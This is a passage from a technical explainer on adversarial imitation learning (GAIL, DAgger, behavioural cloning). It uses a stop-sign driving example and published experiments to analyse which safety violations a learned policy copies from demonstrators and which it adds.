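D(s, a) = ρ_π(s, a) / (ρ_π(s, a) + ρ_D(s, a))

Putting this back into the objective gives, up to a constant shift and scaling, the Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL(ρ_π ‖ m) + KL(ρ_D ‖ m), with m = (ρ_π + ρ_D)/2

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal, so GAIL has the same target as exact matching but penalises a mismatch smoothly.

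The divergence is also symmetric, so it penalises a learner as heavily for leaving out things the demonstrator does as for doing things the demonstrator never does (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*). A learner that never rolls is as far from the 30% driver as a learner that rolls 30% of the time would be from a demonstrator who never rolls.

### The algorithm

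The full objective adds an entropy bonus with weight λ:

min_π max_D { E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_D}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π) }

GAIL approaches the solution by alternating small updates:

1. Start with a random policy network and a random discriminator network.
2. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
3. Adjust the discriminator slightly, raising D on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the demonstrator's.
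4. Charge the learner a cost of log D(s, a) at every step. For each action, add up the costs from that step to the end of the run, and shift the policy towards actions with low totals. The entropy bonus makes the policy a little more random.
5. Go back to step 2.

For step 4, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Many later implementations use a related method, PPO. GAIL improves the policy and the cost function together, so it never has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate cost function.

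GAIL can deal with covariate shift because it adds up the later costs of each action. If the learner brakes late and reaches a stop line too fast, D is high in that unfamiliar state. This raises the total cost of braking late, so the next policy brakes earlier.

In the original paper and here, D is the probability that a pair came from the learner. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) keeps this convention. Many other papers, including *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), define D as the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, so the cost log D becomes a reward of −log(1 − D). It is worth checking which convention a piece of code follows, because using log D as a cost with the reversed D trains the learner to avoid whatever the demonstrator does.

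### The discriminator at the stop sign

Suppose the learner rolls through 5% of signs, which just meets the budget of h = 5 on a trip with 100 signs, and the demonstrator rolls through 30%. Both pass the same number of signs, so these rates can stand in for the occupancy measures. The ideal discriminator gives D = 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30) = 0.143 for rolling and D = 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70) = 0.576 for stopping. The costs are log 0.143 = −1.95 and log 0.576 = −0.55. The learner minimizes cost, and rolling costs 1.4 less than stopping, so GAIL's next update makes it roll more often and exceed the budget.

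The same calculation at other rolling rates gives:

| Learner rolls at | Cost of rolling | Cost of stopping | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of signs | −3.43 | −0.53 | towards rolling |
| 5% | −1.95 | −0.55 | towards rolling |
| 30% | −0.69 | −0.69 | none |
| 60% | −0.41 | −1.01 | towards stopping |

The gap between the two costs is about twice as large at 1% as at 5%, so the incentive to roll gets stronger as the learner gets safer. A designer could cancel this incentive at 5% by adding a penalty of 1.4 for each roll, but at 1% the penalty would have to be 2.9. A later section covers such penalties.

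The entropy bonus makes the learner's policy slightly worse. With two options, entropy is highest at 50%, so the bonus raises the balance point above 30%. With λ = 0.1, the learner settles at about 33%, or three more rolls per trip than the demonstrator. In their experiments, Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task but one. A value of 0.001 helped on that task, but it would have a negligible effect here.

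All this assumes that the discriminator's inputs differ between a roll and a stop. If they leave out the car's speed and braking, D is the same for both, so GAIL rewards them equally.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic small problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Five required a simulated body to run or hop, and the hardest of these used a humanoid with 376 numbers in its state and 17 in its action. In the ninth, Reacher, a two-jointed arm had to touch a target. For demonstrators, they used policies they had trained with TRPO on the true task reward. They sampled datasets of different sizes from these policies, taking about 50 state-action pairs from each run. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two of the earlier feature-based methods, using the same network architecture for every learner.

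The scores below are average task rewards over 50 test runs. The small datasets had 4 demonstration runs (80 for Humanoid), and the large ones had 25 (240 for Humanoid and 18 for Reacher).

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning, small dataset | GAIL, small dataset | Cloning, large dataset | GAIL, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Hopper | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
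| Walker | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,660 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

With four runs of Hopper (about 200 recorded pairs), GAIL matched the demonstrator, while the clone made almost no progress. On Reacher, cloning did better at both dataset sizes, and with four runs GAIL scored below a random policy's −43.2. The small entropy bonus raised GAIL's four-run score to −32.4, still far below the clone's.

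Individual scores in the table are noisy. The Walker clone scored 5,947 with 11 demonstration runs but only 1,599 with 25, and more data should not make a clone that much worse. For the version published at the NIPS conference, Ho and Ermon repeated every task five to seven times except Humanoid, which had the most striking result in the table. GAIL still reached the demonstrator's score on the running tasks with the larger datasets, and its scores varied little between repeats.

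These experiments show that GAIL can copy a demonstrator closely from very few recordings. The demonstrators were under no constraints, and nobody counted constraint violations.

### Training by trial and error

GAIL needs few recordings but a great deal of practice. On Hopper, it used the 200 recorded pairs and 25 million steps of trial and error, in 500 rounds of 50,000 steps. At 20 steps a second, that would be about two weeks of non-stop driving. Humanoid took 75 million steps. One NIPS reviewer of the paper (2016) called this the method's major limitation and remarked that GAIL needs about as much data from the system as it takes to train the demonstrator.

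Unlike cloning and DAgger, GAIL starts with an untrained learner acting at random, with nobody at the controls to correct it. The cost log D measures only resemblance to the demonstrator, so the learner gets no signal to avoid collisions until it has had some and the discriminator has learned to recognise them. Santana notes that this trial and error is potentially risky on physical systems. In practice, training anything that can hurt people almost requires a simulator, and the policy can then encounter states on the road that the simulator never produced.

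Starting from a clone instead of a random policy has turned out to help very little, although Ho and Ermon expected it to speed up learning significantly. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 learners on ten tasks to compare over 50 design choices, and they usually saw the cloned policy get worse soon after adversarial training began. The discriminator and the critic, a third network that estimates future rewards, are still random at that point, so the first updates are based on noise. Starting from a careful clone is therefore unlikely to keep early training safe for long.

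*Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) attributes much of GAIL's need for practice to TRPO, which discards each batch of runs after one update. It also cites the interaction of the three networks, which forces the updates to be small. Off-policy methods repeatedly reuse old runs, and Orsini and colleagues found that these methods needed far fewer steps than PPO. Using them shortens the risky period of practice but doesn't eliminate it.

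GAIfO, a variant of GAIL, can learn from recordings that don't include the demonstrator's actions, because its discriminator compares pairs of successive states. A designer could therefore use footage of other people's cars without any data from the pedals. In the study by Orsini and colleagues, demonstrations without actions worked almost as well as complete ones.

### How a run ends

Many simulators stop a run when something goes wrong, such as the robot falling over, so the sign of the reward can bias the learner toward longer or shorter runs. GAIL's reward, −log D, is always positive, so a longer run gets a higher total reward even if the learner behaves nothing like the demonstrator. The natural-looking alternative, log(1 − D), is always negative, so a learner can improve its total by ending the run early.

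In half of the tasks studied by Orsini and colleagues, runs varied in length and longer runs were associated with better behaviour. On these tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the others. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added an absorbing state, which treats a finished run as continuing in a special state that the discriminator also scores. They concluded that without the absorbing state, the learning came largely from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

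The sign of the reward can make safety results misleading in either direction. If a driving simulator ends the run at every collision, a GAIL learner with an always-positive reward may avoid collisions only because crashing stops it from collecting more reward. The low collision rate then did not come from the demonstrator, and it may vanish when someone changes the reward or lets runs continue after minor contact. With an always-negative reward, the learner may crash early because ending the run stops the penalties.

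### Instability

The learner's objective changes whenever the discriminator updates, and vice versa. If the discriminator gets too accurate, it rates almost everything the learner does as equally wrong, and the costs no longer indicate which changes would help. In 2016, one of the NIPS reviewers raised a related concern that the discriminator's signal has no lower limit and could make the policy updates very noisy.

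The usual countermeasure is to regularise the discriminator. Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, worked nearly as well, and the easier tasks needed no regularisation.

That advice doesn't carry over to every setting. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran GAIL on three small video games under five regularisation schemes, scoring a random policy as 0 and the demonstrator as 1. GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regularisation and 0.32 with spectral normalisation. On one of the games, Asterix, its score fell from 1.18 to 0.22. Since the best choice in one large study was the worst in this one, there is little alternative to tuning GAIL on the task at hand.

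GAIL's training also tends to be unsteady. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) measures how far each run's score strays from its smoothed average, so higher numbers mean less steady learning. GAIL's figure on Hopper was 6.4, against 3.5 for the paper's own method, and GAIL was also less steady on two of the other three tasks. It was steadier on Ant, at 10.1 against 14.8. With swings like these, a policy that meets a safety constraint's budget at one checkpoint may exceed it at the next.

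Training is even harder with human demonstrators, who pause to think and do different things in the same situation. Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL benefited more from regularisation and smaller discriminators with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, which suggests that a discriminator easily overfits to individual quirks. They had human data for only two tasks, but warned that methods tested only on artificial demonstrations, as most are, may do poorly with human ones.

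### Adversarial imitation in 2025 and 2026

By 2021 these difficulties had led some researchers to recommend other methods. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of algorithms in the same set-up and advised trying non-adversarial ones first. Chirra and colleagues, however, describe the results of non-adversarial methods as mixed, with adversarial methods often doing as well or better. They also note that non-adversarial methods are harder to adapt to recordings without actions.

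Researchers still build on GAIL, particularly in robotics. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) deals with a robot whose body differs from the demonstrator's. The method uses the robot's experience to estimate which demonstrated movements it can make, and gives those more weight when training the discriminator. Because the weights reflect only physical feasibility, they don't distinguish allowed movements from feasible ones that break a rule, such as a car's rolling stop.

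GAIL's results remain uneven. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) reports tests of GAIL on groups of robots, using demonstrations from people and trained policies. GAIL learned some missions and copied the demonstrators' quirks along with the useful behaviour. On a mission that required the robots to spread out, it barely improved on the random policies it started from. Two other weaknesses come up often. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) names mode collapse, in which the learner settles on a few of the demonstrator's behaviours and drops the rest. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) argues that adversarial methods can follow the demonstrator so closely that the learner forces a course of action unsuited to its situation.

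The reward itself has also been open to improvement. Chirra and colleagues write GAIL's reward in terms of ℓ = log(ρ_D/ρ_π), which is positive where the demonstrator goes more often than the learner. They had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose about 200 alternative formulas, trained a policy with each, and kept the ones whose policies ended up closest to the demonstrator. The winner was

r(ℓ) = 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · [tanh(ℓ) + 1]

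The reward function found by the search stays between 0 and 1 and falls almost to zero for the near-random behaviour that GAIL still rewards. On the game used for the search, it brought the learner 20% closer to the demonstrator than GAIL did and raised its score by 12.5%. It also outperformed GAIL on other games and control tasks, though GAIL did better under two of the five regularisation schemes.

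The search selected for closeness to the demonstrator, and the new formula has the same effect at the stop sign as the old one. A learner that rolls through 5% of stop signs receives a reward of 0.83 for each roll and 0.15 for each stop, so its rate of rolling moves towards the demonstrator's 30%.

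## Working out which violations the learner will copy and which it will add

A car trained on the stop-sign driver's recordings can roll through a sign for two reasons. If the driver also rolls through signs like that one, the violation is copied. If the driver would have stopped there, the violation is added. More data and better training can remove added violations but tend to preserve copied ones, so anyone deciding whether to keep improving the imitation needs to know which kind they have.

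For a driver who acts at random, the distinction between copied and added violations applies to rates. If the driver rolls through 30% of stop signs and the learner through 35%, then for every 100 signs, 30 of the learner's 35 violations are copied and five are added. A learner that rolls through 20% adds none and omits ten of the driver's 30.

The classification also depends on where the learner is compared with the driver. A learner that brakes late may reach the line at 25 km/h. The driver couldn't stop from there either, so a comparison at the line would class the roll as copied. But the learner added this violation, because the driver would have braked earlier.

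### Violations under DAgger's bound

The proof of DAgger's bound attributes violations to the learner's choices in this way. Ross and colleagues state the bound for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, so the constraint cost can take the place of the task cost. Let Q_C(s, π) be the expected constraint cost from state s to the end of the run if π chooses the action in s and the demonstrator chooses every later one. Then

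J_C(π) = J_C(π_D) + Σ_t E[ Q_C(s_t, π) − Q_C(s_t, π_D) ]

where the average is over the states that the learner reaches. This is an exact equality. Each term is the constraint cost that the learner's choice at step t adds, including any that arises later, and it is negative if the choice prevents violations. If the learner disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction ε of the states it visits, and one different action adds at most u to the remaining constraint cost, then

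J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_D) + uTε

This u can differ greatly from the one for the task. A wrong turn may cost ten minutes without breaking any rule.

Suppose a driver passes 100 stop signs on every trip and rolls through the same 30 quiet ones. Each sign is one step, so T = 100, and a roll at one sign has no effect on the next, so u = 1. A learner that disagrees with this driver at 2% of signs has a J_C of at most 32. The equality also gives a lower limit of 28, because each disagreement can prevent at most one roll. To meet a budget of 5, the learner would have to disagree with the driver at 25 or more signs, which would make it a poor imitator.

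The bound can therefore guarantee that the learner stays within a budget only if the demonstrator already does. For a driver who never rolls, the learner meets the budget if ε is at most 5%.

The requirement is much stricter when mistakes have lasting effects. Suppose the rule is to stay on the road, each step on the verge costs 1, and the demonstrator would need 20 steps to steer back after a mistake. Then u = 20, and a budget of 5 requires ε ≤ 0.25%. A budget of 0.05, which nearly prohibits leaving the road, requires ε ≤ 0.0025%. The constant in DAgger's full guarantee hardly matters beside a task cost in the hundreds, but it could easily exceed a budget of 0.05. More rounds of training shrink the constant but require more labels.

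The bound applies only to the total number of violations. If a learner stops at five of the 30 quiet signs the driver rolls through, but rolls through five others where the driver stops, J_C is still 30, with 25 copied violations and five added ones.

### Violations under GAIL's objective

GAIL brings the learner's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. By the identity from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, J_C is the constraint cost weighted by the occupancy measure, so the gap between learner and demonstrator is

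J_C(π) − J_C(π_D) = Σ (ρ_π − ρ_D) C

If no single step costs more than c_max, the absolute value of the right-hand side is at most c_max times the sum of the absolute differences, so

|J_C(π) − J_C(π_D)| ≤ c_max ‖ρ_π − ρ_D‖₁

When the driver rolls through 30 signs and the learner rolls through five, the distance ‖ρ_π − ρ_D‖₁ is 50, with 25 from rolling and 25 from stopping. The gap in violations is 25. The bound is twice as large because the distance counts each missing roll again as an extra stop, which has no constraint cost. If the constraint cost is never negative and both policies run for the same length of time, one can halve the bound.

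The absolute value makes the bound two-sided. A learner at a distance of 20 from the driver has between 20 and 40 rolls per trip, so it exceeds a budget of 5, as does every learner closer than 50. When the demonstrator is well over budget, good imitation is therefore enough to prove that the policy is unsafe. For a driver who never rolls, the same bound guarantees that a learner at a distance of 10 has at most five rolls per trip, which is within budget.

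GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than this distance, but the two are related. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves a two-sided bound on the reward gap, assuming a perfect discriminator. With the constraint cost in place of the reward, it reads

|J_C(π) − J_C(π_D)| ≤ (2√2 c_max / (1 − γ)) √D_JS

Here the occupancy measures are rescaled to sum to 1, and D_JS is half the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler terms given earlier. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter after discounting. For the driver and the learner with five rolls, D_JS is about 0.059. With a horizon of 100, the bound on the gap is 69 rolls, which is loose. It still implies that any learner whose divergence from this driver is below about 0.008 exceeds a budget of 5.

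Cloning has a weaker guarantee than GAIL. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, proved that cloning's reward gap can grow with the square of the effective horizon, whereas GAIL's grows in proportion to the horizon. Their theorems hold for every reward function up to a given size, so applying them to the constraint cost and to its negative limits how far the learner's cost can rise above or fall below the demonstrator's. At a horizon of 100, the cloning bound multiplies the square root of the training error by 10,000, and the GAIL bound multiplies it by 100. Xu and colleagues also constructed a case in which cloning's gap does grow quadratically. They caution that this doesn't make GAIL better overall, because its advantage depends on its training having succeeded.

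In practice the discriminator is a network of limited size, trained on limited data. If no discriminator in its class can represent the constraint cost, the learner can fool all of them and still commit more violations than the demonstrator. A richer class closes that gap but needs more recordings. Xu and colleagues include a term for sampling error, which for discriminator outputs between −1 and 1 is

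12 √(log(2/δ) / m)

where m is the number of recorded pairs and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million pairs and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 0.023 per step, or 2.3 violations over 100 steps. The actual error may be far smaller. But for a violation that the demonstrator commits once in 10,000 steps, the theorem offers almost no control over how often the learner commits it.

### The effect of the loss function

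When the learner can match the demonstrator exactly, every sensible imitation loss leads to the same policy. The choice of loss matters when the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly, or when the policy is meant to give a single action for each state.

Ke, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, put the main methods in one framework. Let p be the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and q the learner's. An f-divergence is

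D_f(p, q) = Σ q f(p/q)

where f is a convex function that is zero at 1. With f(x) = x log x it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cloning minimises. Another choice of f gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence and so GAIL, apart from the entropy bonus. DAgger minimises an upper limit on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |p − q|. That is the halved distance from the GAIL bound above, this time between whole trajectories.

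The stop-sign driver makes the differences concrete, if nothing in the state distinguishes the 30 rolls from the 70 full stops. A policy that always takes the most common action stops everywhere, and one that matches frequencies rolls through 30% of signs. A policy trained to minimise the squared error in speed learns the average, 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 km/h, and creeps over the line at every sign. The same recordings therefore give a J_C of 0, 30 or 100. This is how the result changes with the driver:

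| How the learner treats varied recordings | Driver rolls at random, 30% of signs | Driver rolls at random, 60% of signs | Driver rolls at the same 30 signs, which the learner can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most common action | 0 rolls | 100 rolls | 30 rolls |
| Matches frequencies | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Averages the speeds | 100 | 100 | 30 |

The choice of loss makes no difference in the last column. The driver always does the same thing in the same situation, so the average action and the most common action are the same.

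The averaging row also depends on how the designer defines the constraint. If the rule allowed speeds up to 5 km/h, the first driver's average of 3 km/h would satisfy it at every sign, and the second driver's average of 6 km/h would violate it at every sign.

### Can the copy be safer than the demonstrator?

One objection to the whole argument is that imitation can filter out a demonstrator's mistakes, and the zero in the table supports it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. They then varied the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always plays that move.

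Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500 at low temperature. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a small share of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so taking the most probable move works like a majority vote.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model that only matches its demonstrators' frequencies earns their average reward, so it can never beat the best of them. If constraint cost is treated as a negative reward, the model can never be safer than the safest driver in the data, provided that all the drivers face the same situations. The vote also works only when the demonstrators make different mistakes. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data.

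A common way to lower the temperature is to raise each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so they sum to 1. At τ = 0.25, a learner trained on the driver who rolls through 30% of signs rolls through only 3.3%, which is within a budget of 5%. But if the driver rolls through 60%, the learner rolls through 84%. So the objection is right about occasional lapses, but when the violation is a habit, lowering the temperature makes the learner worse than the demonstrator.

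Safety violations are probably more consistent across demonstrators than chess blunders are across players. Chess players are all trying to win and make different errors, whereas most drivers who roll through stop signs do it to save time, and they are likely to do it at the same quiet junctions. If only 0.5% of drivers stop fully, as Tesla's Elluswamy said, a majority vote among all drivers would favor rolling through every sign.

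Taking the most common action can even add violations. Suppose parked vans block the car's sensors at some crossings, and the driver brakes at the one in ten of these where a pedestrian steps out. The recordings mostly show the driver carrying on, so the learner never brakes. Matching frequencies would hardly help, since the learner would brake at one in ten of these crossings whether or not a pedestrian was there.

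### Two safe routes and a tree between them

Averaging can produce a violation from demonstrations that contain none. Ke and colleagues describe a driver who passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. The learner's policy is a bell curve of fixed width over steering angles, so it can't represent two separate choices.

If a driver avoids a tree by steering 10 degrees left or 10 degrees right equally often, a learner that always steers right has an average squared error of (0 + 400)/2 = 200. A learner that steers straight at the tree has an error of only 100, so minimizing squared error favors the crash. The learner adds this violation rather than copying it, because the driver never steers into the tree.

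The Kullback–Leibler divergence used in cloning has the same weakness in a more general form. It becomes infinite if the learner never takes a route that the demonstrator sometimes takes, but it has no explicit penalty for going where the demonstrator never goes. The reverse divergence, also used in on-policy distillation, heavily penalises actions the demonstrator would never take but lets the learner leave out a route. In experiments by Ke and colleagues, learners trained on the reverse divergence settled on one of the demonstrated behaviours, while those trained on the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences interpolated unsafely between them.

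Settling on one behaviour works well when all of them are safe, as with the two routes round the tree. At a stop sign, though, the driver sometimes stops fully and sometimes rolls through at 10 km/h. If the driver stops 70% of the time, a narrow policy trained on the reverse divergence gets a lower loss by settling on the stop, but it can get stuck on the roll, which is a local optimum. The loss doesn't take into account which behaviour is legal.

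GAIL's behaviour is hard to predict from its divergence. Ke and colleagues class it with the losses that push a learner to cover every behaviour, but Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call it mode-seeking, meaning it concentrates on some behaviours at the expense of others. They trained it on simulated drivers of four types: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. For about ten seconds, the learner kept to the style of the driver it had taken over from, then it drifted towards an average policy. With a mixed group of drivers, a learner that takes over from a careful driver may therefore pick up some of the others' violations within seconds.

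### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The bounds so far assume a limit on how bad one step can be, and DAgger's also assumes that training can restart after a failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops both assumptions. Its learner acts in a world that never resets, and it can hand any decision to the demonstrator.

The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the most probable models assigns to that action. These lowest values usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to act.

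Suppose there are two leading models of the driver. One predicts that the driver rolls through 30% of stop signs, and the other predicts 10%. The learner takes each action with the lower of the two probabilities, so it rolls through 10% of signs, stops at 70%, and hands over to the driver at the remaining 20%. If any leading model gives an action zero probability, the learner never takes that action on its own.

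Cohen and colleagues proved that the learner asks less and less often and that, with high probability, its behaviour converges to the demonstrator's. Their main safety result concerns any event that would have probability p over t steps with the demonstrator in control. With the learner in control, the probability that the event happens while the true model stays among the leading ones is at most

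K / [ log(K/(27p)) − 3 log log(1 + K^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))) ]³, with K = t² · A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions, w is the prior probability of the true model, and α is a threshold that sets how many models count as leading. The true model drops out with probability at most α/w. As p goes to zero, so does the bound. An event that the demonstrator would make extremely unlikely therefore stays unlikely, however harmful it is.

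The bound shrinks very slowly, though. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.0001, it falls below 1 only if p is smaller than about e^(−1,700,000), which in practice means an event the demonstrator would never cause. The method can do much better than the theorem guarantees. In a toy problem with about half a million candidate models, the learner recommended restaurants to clients who would quit if its suggestions departed from their tastes. Over 20 runs it asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit.

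The theorem limits added violations but doesn't protect against frequent copied ones. The stop-sign driver is almost certain to roll at least once on a trip, so p is close to 1 and the bound is uninformative. Worse, the convergence result implies that the learner will come to roll as often as the driver does. In the example with two models, if the driver's true rate is 30%, the overall rolling rate starts at 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 16% and rises to 30% once the learner has ruled out the other model. Asking for help doesn't prevent this, because the driver who answers also rolls.

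Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the true demonstrator must be on the learner's list of models, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w. The safety result also assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whoever takes it. Other road users might respond differently to a car if they can see that it has no driver.

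### Violations in imitated highway driving

Few studies of imitation count violations separately from task performance, but studies of driver models often do. In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained GAIL and cloning policies on recordings of two Californian highways, with no penalty for unsafe driving. They ran each policy 20 times in each of 1,000 ten-second scenes, with replayed traffic around the car. They measured the collision rate as the fraction of runs in which the car hit another vehicle, and time off road as the average number of steps it spent more than a metre outside the outer road marking.

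The GAIL policies collided less often than comparable clones and, most strikingly, spent less time off road. Apart from GAIL, only a hand-written controller could stay on the road for long. Cloning imitated the human drivers better than GAIL did for about the first two seconds, then accumulated errors, as expected from covariate shift.

The learner almost certainly added the off-road driving. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (2019), which uses recordings from one of the same highways, notes that the vehicles in such data normally don't leave the road.

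The collisions are harder to classify. The replayed cars braked to avoid hitting the learner from behind but otherwise kept to their recorded paths, even if the learner was in the way. The hand-written controller should never have collided, but it collided about as often as the best GAIL policy, so much of that policy's collision rate may come from the simulator. The clones collided more often than the GAIL policy, and this difference is better evidence of added violations because every policy faced the same replayed traffic.

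The learner is most likely to copy the human drivers' violations in how closely they followed other cars. The GAIL policy with a memory of earlier steps closely matched the human distributions of time to collision, speed and acceleration. If the constraint were a minimum time to collision, this policy should break it about as often as the human drivers did. The policy braked hard less often than they did because it rarely took extreme actions. Under a rule against hard braking, it would therefore commit fewer violations than the humans, though some of their hard stops may have prevented a crash.

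A policy can also add violations when conditions change after training. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) put GAIL policies in control of up to 100 cars in the same scene. A policy trained as the only learner among replayed human drivers got worse rapidly as it controlled more cars, because small errors by one car disrupted the cars around it. A version trained with many learners on the road collided, braked hard and left the road less often. Both versions learned from the same kind of human recordings, so the first policy's extra violations were added, not copied from the demonstrators.

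*Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) later found the opposite ranking of GAIL and cloning. It used drone recordings of German highways, 15 for training and 15 for testing. GAIL averaged 34.67 collisions and ordinary cloning 11.43. A clone that could represent several distinct choices at once, which should help with problems like the tree, averaged 10.57. The paper doesn't give the unit for these averages, so only the comparison between methods is informative.

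The human drivers averaged 104 km/h, and both clones came within 1.5 km/h of that. GAIL averaged 123 km/h, so the learner added any speeding that resulted from the extra 19 km/h. It probably added the collisions too, because Yildirim and Fallah say the human recordings don't capture collisions. They attribute the collisions mainly to replayed cars that could not sense the learner. This affected every method, but possibly GAIL more than the others, since a car moving much faster than the traffic meets more vehicles that won't make way.

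This result is consistent with the theory that favours GAIL. The bound on GAIL's violations applies when the divergence from the demonstrator is small, and a policy that drives 18% too fast is far from matching the drivers' behaviour. Yildirim and Fallah suspect that training was unstable. The clones matched the average speed almost exactly and still collided, so a close match on one average is poor evidence that a learner has added no violations.

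## Adding a known constraint to the imitation objective

The losses in DAgger and GAIL do not include the safety rule, so an obvious fix is to add it. This requires a constraint cost that a program can compute. For stop signs, a program can use a speed sensor and a map of the signs to assign a cost of 1 to each rolling stop. The designer does not need a task reward, because the learner can still learn to merge, overtake and park from the recordings.

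The designer can combine the cost with an imitation loss in three main ways: add a fixed penalty for each violation, adjust the penalty during training until the learner meets the budget, or pull each unsafe action towards the nearest safe one.

### Fixed penalties

With a penalty weight w, the learner minimises its distance from the demonstrator plus w J_C(π). Any imitation loss can serve as the distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_D) keeps the algebra short. If the driver rolls at random through 30% of signs, a learner that rolls with probability p has a loss per sign of

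p log(p/0.3) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/0.7) + wp

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (0.3/0.7) e^(−w)

A weight of 1 lowers rolling from 30% to 13.6%, and a weight of about 2.1 lowers it to 5%. No finite weight eliminates rolling, and reducing it to one roll per thousand signs takes a weight of about 6.1.

The right weight is hard to guess because it depends on the driver. If the driver rolls at random through 60% of signs, a weight of 2.1 leaves the learner rolling through 15.5%. If the driver always rolls through the same 30 signs, and the learner estimates a 99% chance of a roll at each of those signs and no chance elsewhere, reducing the learner to five rolls per trip takes a weight of about 6.2. The required weight also depends on the loss. With the first driver, reaching 5% takes a weight of 5.3 under the cloning loss and 1.4 under GAIL's.

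A fixed penalty therefore does not guarantee any particular number of violations. At best, training finds the optimal trade-off for the penalty weight the designer chose.

In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) added fixed penalties to the multi-agent version of GAIL for highway driving and called the result reward-augmented imitation learning. The penalty is R for a collision, R for going more than 10 cm off the road, and R/2 for braking harder than 3 m/s². If several penalties apply at once, only the largest counts, so braking hard during a collision adds no further penalty. In a second version, the penalties start earlier. The off-road penalty rises steadily over the last half-metre before the edge, and the braking penalty starts at 2 m/s².

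They tried values of R between 0 and 5,000 and settled on 2,000 for the abrupt penalties and 1,000 for the smooth ones. In 20-second simulations that began from unseen recordings of the same highway, the penalised policies collided, left the road and braked hard less often than policies trained by the same method without penalties. The penalised policies also stayed closer to the human drivers' positions, speeds and places in the lane.

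The penalty improved the imitation because the demonstrators did not commit violations such as leaving the road. The learner introduced these itself, so the penalty and the imitation loss both discouraged them. When the demonstrators do have a habit of breaking a constraint, such as rolling through stop signs, the imitation loss encourages the violation while the penalty discourages it. The highway results provide little evidence about that case.

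Bhattacharyya and colleagues also proved that training converges to the occupancy measure closest to the demonstrator's among those that contain no forbidden actions. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round. However, the theorem is about a policy that cannot take forbidden actions, whereas the algorithm only penalizes them, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a finite penalty.

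Charging for the violation itself can also come too late. A racing car that enters a bend too fast will hit the wall whatever it does next. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, therefore penalised the approach to such states. Their loss is

‖π(y) − π_D(s)‖² − w log P(next state is safe)

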